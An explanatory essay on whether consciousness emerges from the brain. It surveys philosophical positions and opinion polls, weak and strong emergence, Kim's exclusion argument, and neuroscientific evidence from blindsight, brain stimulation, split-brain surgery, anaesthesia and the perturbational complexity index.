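# Does Consciousness Emerge from the Brain? Neural Explanation, Panpsychism and Contemplative Reports as Evidence

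## What has to be explained and the main answers

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the look of a red traffic light, the ache of a bad tooth or the taste of coffee. Almost everyone who studies it agrees that human experience depends on the brain in some way, since an anaesthetic or a knock on the head can take it away. They disagree about what kind of dependence this is. Many scientists and philosophers hold that neural activity produces experience and that neuroscience will eventually explain how. Others think no description of neurons could explain experience, and that an explanation has to start from something else, perhaps from experience as a basic feature of matter. Researchers also disagree about evidence, particularly about whether people with long training in meditation can observe their own minds well enough to tell scientists something they would otherwise miss.

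In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes how the bet ended in New York in June 2023. Researchers had just presented tests of two leading theories, and some results favoured one and some the other. Koch conceded and offered the same bet for another 25 years, which Chalmers accepted. The bet was only about whether anyone would find the pattern. Chalmers had argued since 1994 that no strictly physical process could account for why perception comes with experience, and he could have lost the bet without giving up that argument.

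### What the word covers

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like, from its own point of view, to be that creature. He thought there is something it is like for a bat to find its way by echo, even though humans cannot imagine what. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and they apply the same test to single states, so a pain is phenomenally conscious because there is something it is like to be in pain. Reacting to the world is not enough. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) point out in *Consciousness science* that a phone camera and a carnivorous plant both respond to their surroundings, yet we have little reason to think either feels anything. In the debate about the brain, "consciousness" and "experience" usually carry this phenomenal sense, but "consciousness" is also used for three other things.

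Consciousness can mean wakefulness. Mahajan (2026) observes in *The Search for Consciousness* that, in ordinary talk, a conscious person is one who has not fainted or fallen asleep. But someone having a nightmare is asleep and frightened, so experience can go on without wakefulness.

Another is the ability to use and report information, which the philosopher Ned Block named access consciousness. A driver who sees brake lights ahead can press the pedal, plan a detour and mention the traffic to a passenger, because the information is available for all of these. How the red looks to the driver is a separate question. Access and experience usually occur together, and researchers dispute whether either ever occurs without the other. If you notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops, you may have heard it all along without being able to say so, or you may have heard nothing until the change.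 In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022), 60.6% of the 166 consciousness researchers surveyed thought that experience extends beyond what a person can access.

Self-consciousness is the awareness of oneself as the one having the experience. A person who walks into a party wondering how they look has a lot of it. The same person may have almost none when absorbed in a film, even though they still experience the film vividly.

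These distinctions affect how we interpret experiments. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth concede that their field has studied the functions of consciousness more than its felt character, partly because functions are easier to study in a laboratory. A finding about what lets people report a stimulus may therefore be about reporting rather than felt experience.

### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

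Chalmers divides the problem of explaining consciousness in two. His "easy problems" include how the brain directs attention, integrates information, controls behaviour, produces reports and switches between waking and sleep. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, notes that these are easy only by comparison and may take decades to solve. Still, we know that a solution would be a mechanism that does the job. The hard problem is why any physical process comes with experience at all. One could apparently describe every mechanism and how it does its job without explaining why any of it feels like anything from the inside.

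A closely related idea is the explanatory gap, the apparent failure of physical facts to explain how an experience feels. Suppose physiologists had a complete account of what happens when a hand touches a hot pan, from the nerve endings in the skin through the spinal cord to the cortex and back to the muscles that pull the arm away. The account would cover everything the pain does, but it would not seem to explain why the pain hurts in the way it does, when it might have felt like a tingle or like nothing. The failure is called "apparent" because people disagree about whether the gap lies in nature or only in our present understanding.

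The puzzle is older than brain science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* traces one version to Leibniz's *Monadology*, written in 1714. Leibniz imagined walking through an enlarged brain as one walks through a mill. The visitor would see parts at work but no conscious thought. In 1866 the biologist T. H. Huxley wrote that how irritated nervous tissue produces consciousness is as inexplicable as the appearance of the djinn when Aladdin rubs the lamp.

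A neural correlate of consciousness is the minimal brain activity that is sufficient for a given conscious experience. "Minimal" excludes activity that merely keeps the person alive and awake. To find a correlate, researchers typically compare the brain's response to a stimulus that people see with its response to one they miss. This comparison also picks up activity that leads up to the experience or follows from it, such as getting ready to answer the experimenter, so it doesn't isolate the correlate on its own. Finding a correlate also doesn't show that the brain produces the experience, so a person who believes in an immaterial soul can accept every correlate that neuroscience finds.

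Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical facts. On this view, a world physically identical to ours would have the same experiences.

### The main answers

The positions differ in what they treat as basic, and each starting point leaves something to explain.

| Position | What it takes as basic | What it has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak emergence | Physical parts and their laws. Experience is a surprising higher-level fact that one could in principle deduce from them. | How the deduction would go, since nobody can yet carry it out |
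| Identity of mind and brain | Physical processes. A pain simply is a certain brain process. | Why one thing should seem like two, and why this process is pain and not some other feeling |
| Strong emergence | Physical parts, plus something new that arises from them and that nobody could deduce from them even in principle | Why the new thing arises where it does, and whether it affects the physical world in turn |
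| Illusionism | Physical processes. Phenomenal experience, as people usually conceive of it, does not exist. | Why people are so sure that they have it |
| Panpsychism | Matter whose fundamental constituents already involve experience | How many tiny experiences could make up one human mind |
| Idealism | Mind or experience. The physical world depends on it. | Why there is a stable world that everyone shares, and why damage to a brain changes a mind |
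| Dualism | Both the physical and the mental, neither reducible to the other | How the two connect, and why the mental depends so closely on the brain |

Weak emergence, identity theory and illusionism are physicalist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose views come close to illusionism, held, in Love's summary, that our intuitions about the nature of experience mislead us, and that seeing red consists only of the states that lead us to act and speak as we do. He did not deny that people see colours and feel pain.

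The stronger form of dualism, held by Descartes, takes the mind to be a separate substance, and few philosophers now defend it. The weaker form, property dualism, accepts a single natural substance but holds that it has mental properties that physical explanation cannot reach. This view is very close to strong emergence, and *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* (2024) gives strong emergence a decisive role in the case for property dualism. Other writers classify emergence as a form of physicalism, so someone who says that consciousness "emerges from the brain" could be either a property dualist or a physicalist.

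Functionalists identify a mental state with the job it does, whatever material does that job. Functionalism is the most popular single answer among philosophers. It is not listed in the table because it fits more than one row, though most functionalists are physicalists.

### How opinion divides

Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, writes that most contemporary theorists take consciousness to be purely physical, while a significant minority do not. The best numbers for philosophers come from late 2020, when 1,785 of them, about 23% of those invited, completed a questionnaire from the philosophy database PhilPapers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 51.9% accepted or leaned toward physicalism about the mind and 32.1% toward non-physicalism (1,733 answers). A narrower question on consciousness drew 1,020 answers:

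| Position | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% |
| Dualism | 22.0% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | 7.6% |
| Eliminativism (there is no such thing as consciousness, or not as usually conceived) | 4.5% |
| Other | 29.1% |

The question did not offer emergence as an option, so the results don't show how many philosophers believe in it. It also left out idealism, which 6.6% of 1,764 respondents chose on a separate question about the external world. A small share chose panpsychism, which was not an option in the 2009 edition, according to *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) on the blog Conscience and Consciousness.

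Of 998 philosophers asked whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62.4% said yes and 29.8% said no. Non-physicalists and undecided philosophers together make up just under half of the sample, so even if all of them said yes, a fair number of physicalists must have done so too (assuming that the people who answered the questions about physicalism and the hard problem are broadly alike). These physicalists presumably think the problem has a physical solution, or that it reflects how we think about experience rather than what experience is.

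Consciousness researchers show the same pattern more sharply. Of the 166 whom Francken and colleagues surveyed at conferences in 2018 and 2019, 67.5% thought a scientific explanation of every function and behaviour would still leave something out, and 67.3% thought a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness was possible. At least a third of the sample must therefore have held both views. Some of this overlap may come from the wording, since Francken and colleagues acknowledge that the first question could be read in more than one way.

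*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) asked a similar group, 247 people at two conferences in 2025, which theories they found most promising, and let them choose any number. Global workspace theory, on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, came first with 39%. Biological theories had 33%, panpsychist ones 15%, illusionist ones 14%, and dualist and idealist ones 7% each. Finding a theory promising is much weaker than believing it, and only 5% of the same people said that any particles are conscious. Among philosophers in 2020, support was similarly higher for panpsychism (7.6%) than for conscious particles (2.0%). Some panpsychists may locate basic experience in fields or in the universe as a whole, but a good part of panpsychism's support seems to be interest more than conviction.

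Neuroscientists lean further toward reduction, though the evidence is weaker. For *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) emailed some 280,000 authors in the spring of 2025 and analysed 2,657 responses. The response rate was 1.39%, and people who already cared about the topic may well have been more likely to respond. Among respondents, 63.6% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to brain function, but 42.9% agreed that mental activity is *not* entirely reducible to the nervous system, and 36.7% agreed with a statement of dualism. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one respondent in twenty agreed, at least partially, with both of these opposing claims. Only 38.2% thought that neuroscience can explain the hard problem, now or in the future. I would treat each percentage only as a sign that many neuroscientists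 have no settled view of how the brain relates to the mind.

### Emergence and contemplation answer different questions

The "emergent" and "contemplative" views of consciousness address different questions. Emergence is a claim about what consciousness is and where it comes from. The contemplative proposal, at its most modest, is a claim about method. It is that people trained in meditation can notice and describe features of experience that others miss, and that science should use their reports. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) asks separately whether consciousness is a product of complex physical organisation and whether anyone can reliably report and rigorously study first-person experience.

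Someone can believe that the brain produces experience and still treat contemplative reports as evidence. A neuroscientist with this view might ask experienced meditators to describe their attention from moment to moment while recording their brain activity, which is roughly the method of the research programme called neurophenomenology. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth want more work of this kind as a route to the biophysical basis of consciousness. A dualist, meanwhile, can consistently think meditators' reports are worthless.

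Consciousness research already relies on first-person evidence. Francken and colleagues asked their respondents to rank the best ways of telling whether someone has consciously perceived a stimulus. Respondents put the person's own report of having seen it in their top three 97 times, and neural measures 24 times. Most of them also expected a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness to be possible.

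Contemplative reports conflict with emergence when someone draws a conclusion about reality from them. A meditator who says "I was aware, and there was no thought, no body and no self" is describing an experience, and a believer in emergence can accept the description as data about what brains can do. The metaphysical claim that awareness does not need a body requires a further argument, because the meditator had a working brain the whole time.

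## Stating exactly what "emerges from the brain" claims

Physicalists and property dualists can both say that consciousness emerges from the brain. Both mean roughly what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes as dependence combined with autonomy. Consciousness depends on what the brain's parts do but is also in some way independent of them. They disagree about how independent it is, which the word "emerges" leaves open.

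### Weak and strong emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the lower level, even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is unexpected. A phenomenon could fit both definitions, but "weak emergence" usually refers to surprising facts that can be deduced from the lower level.

"In principle" sets aside limits of time, memory and skill. Tiny differences in the air now make large differences later, so nobody can work out months ahead where a tornado will form, even though a tornado is nothing more than moving air.

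Chalmers's example of weak emergence is the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step all the cells change together, according to how many of their eight neighbours are live:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
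- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Here is a glider going through one full cycle, with live cells marked #:

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the topmost live cell and the left-hand cell in the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so they die. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells (the leftmost cell of the second row and the cell just below the middle of the row of three) have exactly three live neighbours, so they come alive. Applying the rules three more times gives the original shape again, one cell lower and one cell further right. After 400 steps on an otherwise empty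 grid, the glider has moved 100 cells down and 100 to the right.

The rules contain nothing about gliders or movement, and no individual cell moves. Someone who had read only the rules would probably not expect a shape to move across the grid. But anyone can work out the glider's movement by hand from the rules and the starting cells alone, so that movement is only weakly emergent.

A weakness of this definition is that what surprises one person may be obvious to another. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, replace surprise with a test. The test uses a map that turns a full description of the cells into a coarser one, such as "glider at this position". One can run the cells forward and then apply the map, or apply the map first and then run the coarse description forward by its own rule. If both routes always give the same result, the coarse description is emergent.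 The glider's coarse rule is "one down and one right every four steps", which works as long as no other live cells get in the way.

Applied to consciousness, weak emergence is the claim that experience relates to neurons roughly as the glider relates to the cells. If so, someone with enough knowledge and computing power could work out from the physical facts that a person is in pain and what the pain is like. Critics question the comparison because a glider is just a pattern of live cells over time, and it is not obvious that pain is just a pattern of neurons firing.

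### Supervenience and extra laws

Believers in weak and strong emergence can agree that experience never differs unless something physical differs too, a relation philosophers call supervenience. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, a leading critic of emergence, argues in *Emergence* (2006) that emergentists have to accept it. If a neural configuration came with pain on Monday and with nothing on Tuesday, Kim sees no reason to say that the pain emerges from that configuration.

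Supervenience can hold as a matter of logic or only by natural law. It is logical in the Game of Life, where two grids with the same live cells at every step cannot differ in whether they contain a glider, because such a difference would make no sense. If experience supervenes on the brain only by natural law, the idea of a physical duplicate of you with different experiences makes sense, but the laws of our world rule it out. The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind's *Emergence* (2013) illustrates this with God creating the world. If experience supervenes logically, God has finished once he has made all the particles and the laws of physics. If it supervenes only by natural law, he still has to add laws linking brain states to experiences, and he could have left them out.

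In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the British philosopher C. D. Broad called laws of this general kind trans-ordinal. A trans-ordinal law links the properties of a whole to the parts one level down, and nobody could derive it from laws found at lower levels. Broad observed that a person who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave from its construction and some general rules about springs and rigid bodies. But as far as he knew, chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying samples of it, not by studying silver and chlorine separately or in other compounds.

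Chemistry turned out to be more like the clock. We don't need a special law to explain why water boils at 100°C while hydrogen sulphide, a similar compound, boils at about −60°C. The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind explains that the water molecule's shape gives it oppositely charged ends, so water molecules attract one another, which keeps water liquid at room temperature.

Broad had allowed for this possibility, but he treated smells as a separate case. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry is purely mechanical, the archangel could deduce ammonia's structure, its solubility in water and the changes it causes in the nose and olfactory nerve. But he could not know that these changes come with a smell, let alone that particular smell, unless someone told him or he had smelled ammonia himself. The success of chemistry therefore does not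 refute Broad's claim about experience. It does show that a property can look irreducible simply because the science is young, but Broad thought this explanation could apply only to things that can be described as parts moving and changing their arrangement.

### Why Chalmers makes one exception

Chalmers's view is close to Broad's. He thinks that duplicating a person's brain state would also duplicate their consciousness, but only because of psychophysical laws, which are basic laws of nature linking physical states to experiences. He concludes that nobody could deduce experience from physics, based on two thought experiments, one about a colour scientist who has never seen red and the other about a physical copy of our world without consciousness.

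Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a superhuman calculator given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including biology and economics. Someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could work out where the molecules were, even without deriving the laws of chemistry from the laws of physics. Galen Strawson, by contrast, finds even a single case of brute emergence unintelligible.

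Weak and strong emergence have opposite consequences for physicalism. If consciousness is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, a complete account of the physical facts and laws leaves something out. If it is weakly emergent, the physical account is complete, and consciousness is another example of what can follow from simple laws.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Most emergentists want consciousness to have effects. For example, pain seems to make people see doctors, and hunger seems to make them open the fridge. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) argues that emergent properties cannot have this causal role.

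Suppose you lower a hand into a bath and take it out again because the water hurts. (A spinal reflex can pull a hand off a hot stove before any pain begins, so a slower case is better.) Let N be the brain state from which the pain emerges. Kim's argument then comes to this:

1. N guarantees the pain, by natural law.
2. The pain is distinct from N and not reducible to it.
3. The pain causes the hand to withdraw.
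4. N is a sufficient cause of the withdrawal.
5. An event with one sufficient cause does not also have a second, separate one, except in rare coincidences such as two bullets reaching a heart at once.

Premises 2, 4 and 5 together imply that premise 3 is false, so the pain does not cause the withdrawal. Kim gets premise 4 from premise 1 by arguing that if N guarantees the pain, and the pain guarantees the withdrawal, then N guarantees the withdrawal.

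Kim rejects the view that N causes the pain and the pain then moves the hand in a single causal chain, because he holds that emergence is not a kind of causation. There is already a physical path from N through the motor nerves to the hand, and he cannot see how there could be a separate path from the pain.

An emergentist might concede that pain doesn't move the hand but say it still causes other mental states, such as worry about a burn. But the worry has to emerge from its own neural state, and nothing can cause an emergent state without causing the neural state beneath it. Ibuprofen, for example, relieves pain by changing the neural state beneath the pain. Pain could therefore cause worry only by changing the brain, and Kim's argument applies to that change too.

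### What an emergentist can say

One response is to accept the conclusion and adopt epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences arise from physical events but have no physical effects. Samuel Alexander, an early emergentist, compared such an experience to a nobleman who lives off his inferiors' work and is "kept for show". A more serious problem is that pain would play no part in making anyone say "That hurts". People's reports could still be accurate, because psychophysical laws might ensure that their words match their feelings.

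In *Phenomenal Emergence*, Stephan (2004) shows that the usual case for strong emergence gives no reason to think that experience causes anything. He finds two kinds of irreducibility in Broad's work. Some properties, like the smell of ammonia, are irreducible because no description of how the parts behave amounts to a description of the property. Others would be irreducible because the parts behave differently inside the whole, in ways that do not follow from their behaviour in simpler arrangements. Only the second kind would suggest that the whole influences its parts. The arguments about consciousness concern what experience is like, so even if they succeed, they establish only the first kind.

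Many emergentists have wanted more than this. The neurophysiologist Roger Sperry believed in downward causation, in which a higher-level property affects events at the level from which it emerges. He thought conscious states control the flow of nerve impulses, much as a wheel rolling downhill carries its atoms along. Kim sees nothing strange in the general idea, since a falling vase that weighs a kilogram scatters air molecules although no part of it weighs a kilogram. But he thinks it is circular for a state to alter the conditions on which it depends at that same moment. If the effect comes a moment later, the circularity disappears, but the exclusion argument then applies, because N was also there beforehand and could have caused the effect.

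An emergentist can still reply that premise 4 is ambiguous. N may be sufficient for the withdrawal given all the laws of nature, including one by which N gives rise to pain and another by which pain moves the hand, without being sufficient given the laws of physics alone. Without the extra laws, the same neurons might behave differently and the hand might stay in the water. Kim's argument from premise 1 to premise 4 does not rule this out. The emergentist's position is consistent, but it commits them to saying that physics cannot fully predict what a brain does.

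Others reject premise 5 and say that the pain and N both cause the withdrawal every time. Kim thinks this is implausible, and also disappointing for emergentists, who wanted the pain to contribute something new. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether the same argument would make all causation above fundamental physics an illusion, so that a brick could not break a window. Kim's account of reduction suggests that it would not, because a property that is reducible to its physical base is nothing more than that base on each occasion, and so keeps its causal powers. The brick could then still break the window. Pain could also still cause the withdrawal, but only if it is reducible, in which case premise 2 is false and pain is not strongly emergent.

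### The objection from physics

Physicists make a similar objection. A brain consists of electrons, quarks and other particles, and quantum field theory predicts how any given state of those particles will change. Carroll and Parola argue that if consciousness is strongly emergent, those predictions must be wrong for electrons in a brain. Carroll (2016), in *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, rejects a view on which the laws for electrons and nuclei would have to depend on whether the particles belong to a conscious creature. Hossenfelder (2020), in *What is emergence?*, adds that there is no known example of strong emergence in nature.

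Nobody can calculate what particle physics predicts for a whole brain. When readers raised this kind of objection, Hossenfelder answered that the theory applies to any number of particles, and that anyone who thinks it fails in large systems has to provide evidence. This is a good reason to doubt downward causation, although it relies on the theory's success elsewhere rather than on tests of brains.

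The objection doesn't rule out every kind of strong emergence. One of Hossenfelder's readers pointed out that a phenomenon might not be derivable from a theory even though the theory is correct. Chalmers's distinction between emergent qualities and emergent behaviour shows how this could happen. If brain states gave rise to experiences by psychophysical law, and those experiences had no effects, every electron would behave exactly as quantum field theory predicts, yet nobody could deduce the experiences from the theory. The conflict with physics arises only if the experiences also affect the electrons.

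Carroll also answers this in the abstract of *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), where he says that if the known laws stay as they are, it is hard to imagine how basic mental features could help explain anything. He is discussing theories that treat mind as fundamental, but strong emergentists have the same problem. Either experience changes what particles do or it seems to do nothing, a dilemma close to Kim's.

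Defenders of downward causation have some replies. Stephan observes that if a physical system as a whole influenced its own parts, every physical event could still have a physical cause. Downward causation then need not be supernatural, but physicists would have to add a new kind of influence to those they already recognise, so known physics would still have to change, as Carroll argues. Chalmers considers downward causation coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it. He thinks the most likely place for it is quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a system jumps to a new state when a measurement occurs, but nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement, so perhaps consciousness triggers the jump. If the results still followed the usual probabilities, however, it is unclear how a pain could steer them towards lifting a hand out of a bath.

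Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues against Carroll that reality could have mental aspects without any change to the known laws of physics. But on Simpson's theory, the mental properties belong to the cosmos as a whole and explain its lawful order, so the theory gives little support to the view that consciousness emerges from brains.

### When nothing is produced

According to the identity theory, the pain *is* N, just as Clark Kent is Superman. Since they are one thing, N doesn't produce the pain, and no law has to connect them. The exclusion argument then fails because premise 2 is false. The pain moves the hand because N does.

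Kim describes how a scientist might establish such an identity. First, the scientist defines the property by its causal role. A gene, for example, is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring. Next, the scientist finds what plays that role, here DNA, and explains how it does so. Pain could similarly be defined as the state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically makes an animal pull away. If N fits this definition, one can deduce that a person in N is in pain without using a psychophysical law. Kim doubts that such a definition captures how pain feels. He says that if the emergentists were right about anything, they were probably right about the felt qualities of experience, though by his own argument those qualities would then have no effects.

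Some physicalists agree that nobody could deduce how pain feels from the physical facts, but think the obstacle lies in our concepts. Similarly, Lois Lane could know a great deal about Clark Kent without being able to deduce that he is Superman. The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind calls this epistemological emergence, because it concerns what people can know and not what exists. Read literally, Chalmers's definition would count it as strong emergence, even though these physicalists believe in no new laws or properties. Even if nobody could deduce how pain feels from the physical facts, it takes a further argument to show that the feeling is something extra.

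Weak emergence is compatible with identity. A glider in the Game of Life is the live cells changing in a particular pattern, not something the cells give off. Someone who thinks experience is weakly emergent can likewise say that experience is neurons changing in a particular pattern.

### Questions for anyone who says "emerges"

Three questions will usually bring out which of these views a person holds:

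1. Could anyone, given unlimited knowledge and computing power, deduce the experience from the physical facts?
2. Does the experience have physical effects, and if so, does it have causal powers beyond those of the neurons?
3. Are there basic laws in addition to those of physics, and if so, do they only link experiences to brain states or do they also change what particles do?

Carroll insists on the last of these in the 2024 podcast *Emergence and Layers of Reality*. He says a theory of consciousness is not yet successful if its supporters cannot say whether it is compatible with the known laws of physics.

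| Position | Deducible from the physical facts? | Physical effects? | Laws beyond physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak emergence | Yes, in principle | Yes, through the neurons | None |
| Identity theory | Its supporters disagree | Yes, because the experience is a brain process | None |
| Strong emergence with epiphenomenalism | No | None | Laws linking brain states to experiences |
| Strong emergence with downward causation | No | Yes, with powers of its own | Laws linking brain states to experiences, and laws by which experiences affect particles |

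## Weighing the evidence that consciousness depends on the brain

Weak emergentists, strong emergentists and identity theorists all expect that changing a person's brain will change their experience. Injuries, electrical stimulation, surgery and drugs all change experience by altering the brain, often in ways researchers can predict. This is the best evidence that consciousness emerges from the brain, but panpsychists and even some idealists expect most of the same results.

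### Brain damage and blindsight

Most signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. A stroke that destroys part of this cortex leaves a person blind in the matching part of the visual field, even though the eyes still work.

Some of these people can respond to things they say they cannot see, an ability known as blindsight. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (de Gelder, Tamietto and colleagues, 2008) describes TN, a man who had lost his primary visual cortex on both sides after two strokes. The researchers asked him to walk without his cane down a corridor with obstacles in it. He walked round every one, although he was not aware of seeing any.

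Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, used bets to test a second patient, GY. On each of 200 trials he said whether a faint pattern had appeared in his blind field, then bet a small or a large sum on being right. He was right about 70% of the time but bet high on only about half of his correct answers. He could have won more by betting high, so he apparently couldn't tell how well he was doing.

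A second route from the eye may explain these results. According to *Blindsight explained and conscious perception* (2019), about 10% of the fibres in the optic nerve go to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. The images that form there are blurry and colourless. If so, people need the visual cortex for ordinary seeing, but not for every use of visual information. The philosopher Ian Phillips disagrees, arguing that blindsight patients still have some conscious vision, though it is very poor, and are cautious about reporting it. If he is right, the damage has still taken away most of their visual experience, but their cases don't show that people can perceive without any experience.

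### Electrical stimulation

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find out where seizures start, which lets researchers change brain activity and ask the patient what happens. In *Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception* (2012), Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues stimulated two spots on the underside of one man's brain that respond strongly to faces. He told the doctor in front of him, "You just turned into somebody else." The doctor's face seemed to sag and change shape, while his suit and tie looked the same. The patient reported no change when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current.

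Pain is much harder to produce. In *Stimulation of the human cortex and the experience of pain* (2012), Mazzola, Isnard and colleagues reviewed 4,160 stimulations of the cortex in 164 patients and found that only 1.4% caused pain. Nearly all the painful sites lay in a small region in and around the back of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain.

*Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* describes two experiments in which electrical stimulation of the central thalamus roused monkeys from anaesthesia. The experiments provide direct evidence about wakefulness, but the monkeys could not say what they felt, so their experience can only be inferred.

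### Split-brain surgery

To stop severe seizures from spreading, surgeons occasionally cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and it receives the right side of the visual field. The right half controls the left hand and receives the left side of the visual field.

In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Gazzaniga and LeDoux describe showing a patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, his right hand picked a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the snowy scene, so he seems to have made up a reason for the shovel.

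Some researchers concluded that split-brain surgery creates two conscious minds. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, after testing two patients. Both patients could report whether an object had appeared and where it was, on either side, answering aloud or with either hand. But they could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides were the same. Critics reply that the hemispheres may exchange simple information through deeper pathways that surgery left intact, or by cueing each other with small movements. On either interpretation, cutting nerve fibres changed what a person could combine in a single judgement, which counts against the view that the unity of the mind owes nothing to the brain.

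### Anaesthesia

Many anaesthetists think the drugs work by damping activity throughout the brain. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, argue that one common class of anaesthetics acts mainly on a tiny area of the brainstem, the stalk that connects the brain to the spinal cord. They injected tiny doses of pentobarbital at points throughout the rat brain, and the drug worked in only one small area, which has a half on each side of the brain. A dose of 10 nanolitres, enough to reach about 1,900 neurons, made a rat limp and unresponsive to pain within a minute or two. Injections less than a millimetre away had no effect, and neither did the same dose in the bloodstream.

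Destroying the area did not put the rats into a coma. They slept less than before, and they lost the reflex that turns them upright only at nearly lethal doses of the drug. Baron and Devor therefore compare the area to a switch that acts on distant parts of the brain and deny that it is the "center of consciousness".

People who wake from an anaesthetic usually remember nothing, but they may have had experiences and forgotten them. Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Incidence of connected consciousness after tracheal intubation*. They used a cuff to keep the muscle-relaxing drug out of one forearm, so that aware patients could squeeze the researcher's hand. Of 260 patients, 12 (4.6%) squeezed when asked, and five of those squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. Few patients remembered the operation afterwards. Having no memory of an operation is therefore weaker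 evidence of having had no experience than it seems, and researchers have looked for a measure that does not rely on memory or movement.

### The perturbational complexity index

The best-tested measure of this kind is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. Researchers give the cortex a brief magnetic knock and measure how complicated its response is. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, describe the equipment, and *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* sets out the calculation. It goes like this:

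1. A coil held against the head carries a current of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds. The magnetic field passes through the skull and sets off activity in a small patch of cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) for the next 300 milliseconds. Researchers usually average more than 100 pulses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out.
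3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It then fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there and 0 if it did not.
4. A compression method related to the one behind zip files counts how many different pieces it needs to rebuild the table.

The method works through the digits from left to right and cuts off a new piece as soon as it meets a sequence that has not occurred before. Two strings of 16 digits show the difference:

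```
0101010101010101  ->  0 | 1 | 01010101010101             (3 pieces)
0110100011011001  ->  0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 011011 | 001    (6 pieces)
```

Both strings contain eight ones, but after two digits the first only repeats itself. The final step adjusts the count for the size of the table and the amount of activity in it:

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the table. H equals −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of entries that are ones. For a large table, a random pattern scores close to 1 and a simple repeating pattern, like the first string above, close to 0. The adjustment prevents a brain from scoring high just because the pulse activated more of it.

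A brain in dreamless sleep scores low because the response stays close to the stimulated spot, as *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* notes. It also scores low if the whole cortex responds in the same way at once. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and differs from place to place. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, found these ranges:

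| Group | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthetic | 0.12–0.31 |
| Patients who are awake but show no sign of awareness (the "vegetative state") | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious patients, who show limited or intermittent signs of awareness | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in patients, who are fully aware but almost completely paralysed | 0.51–0.62 |
| Healthy people who are awake | 0.44–0.67 |

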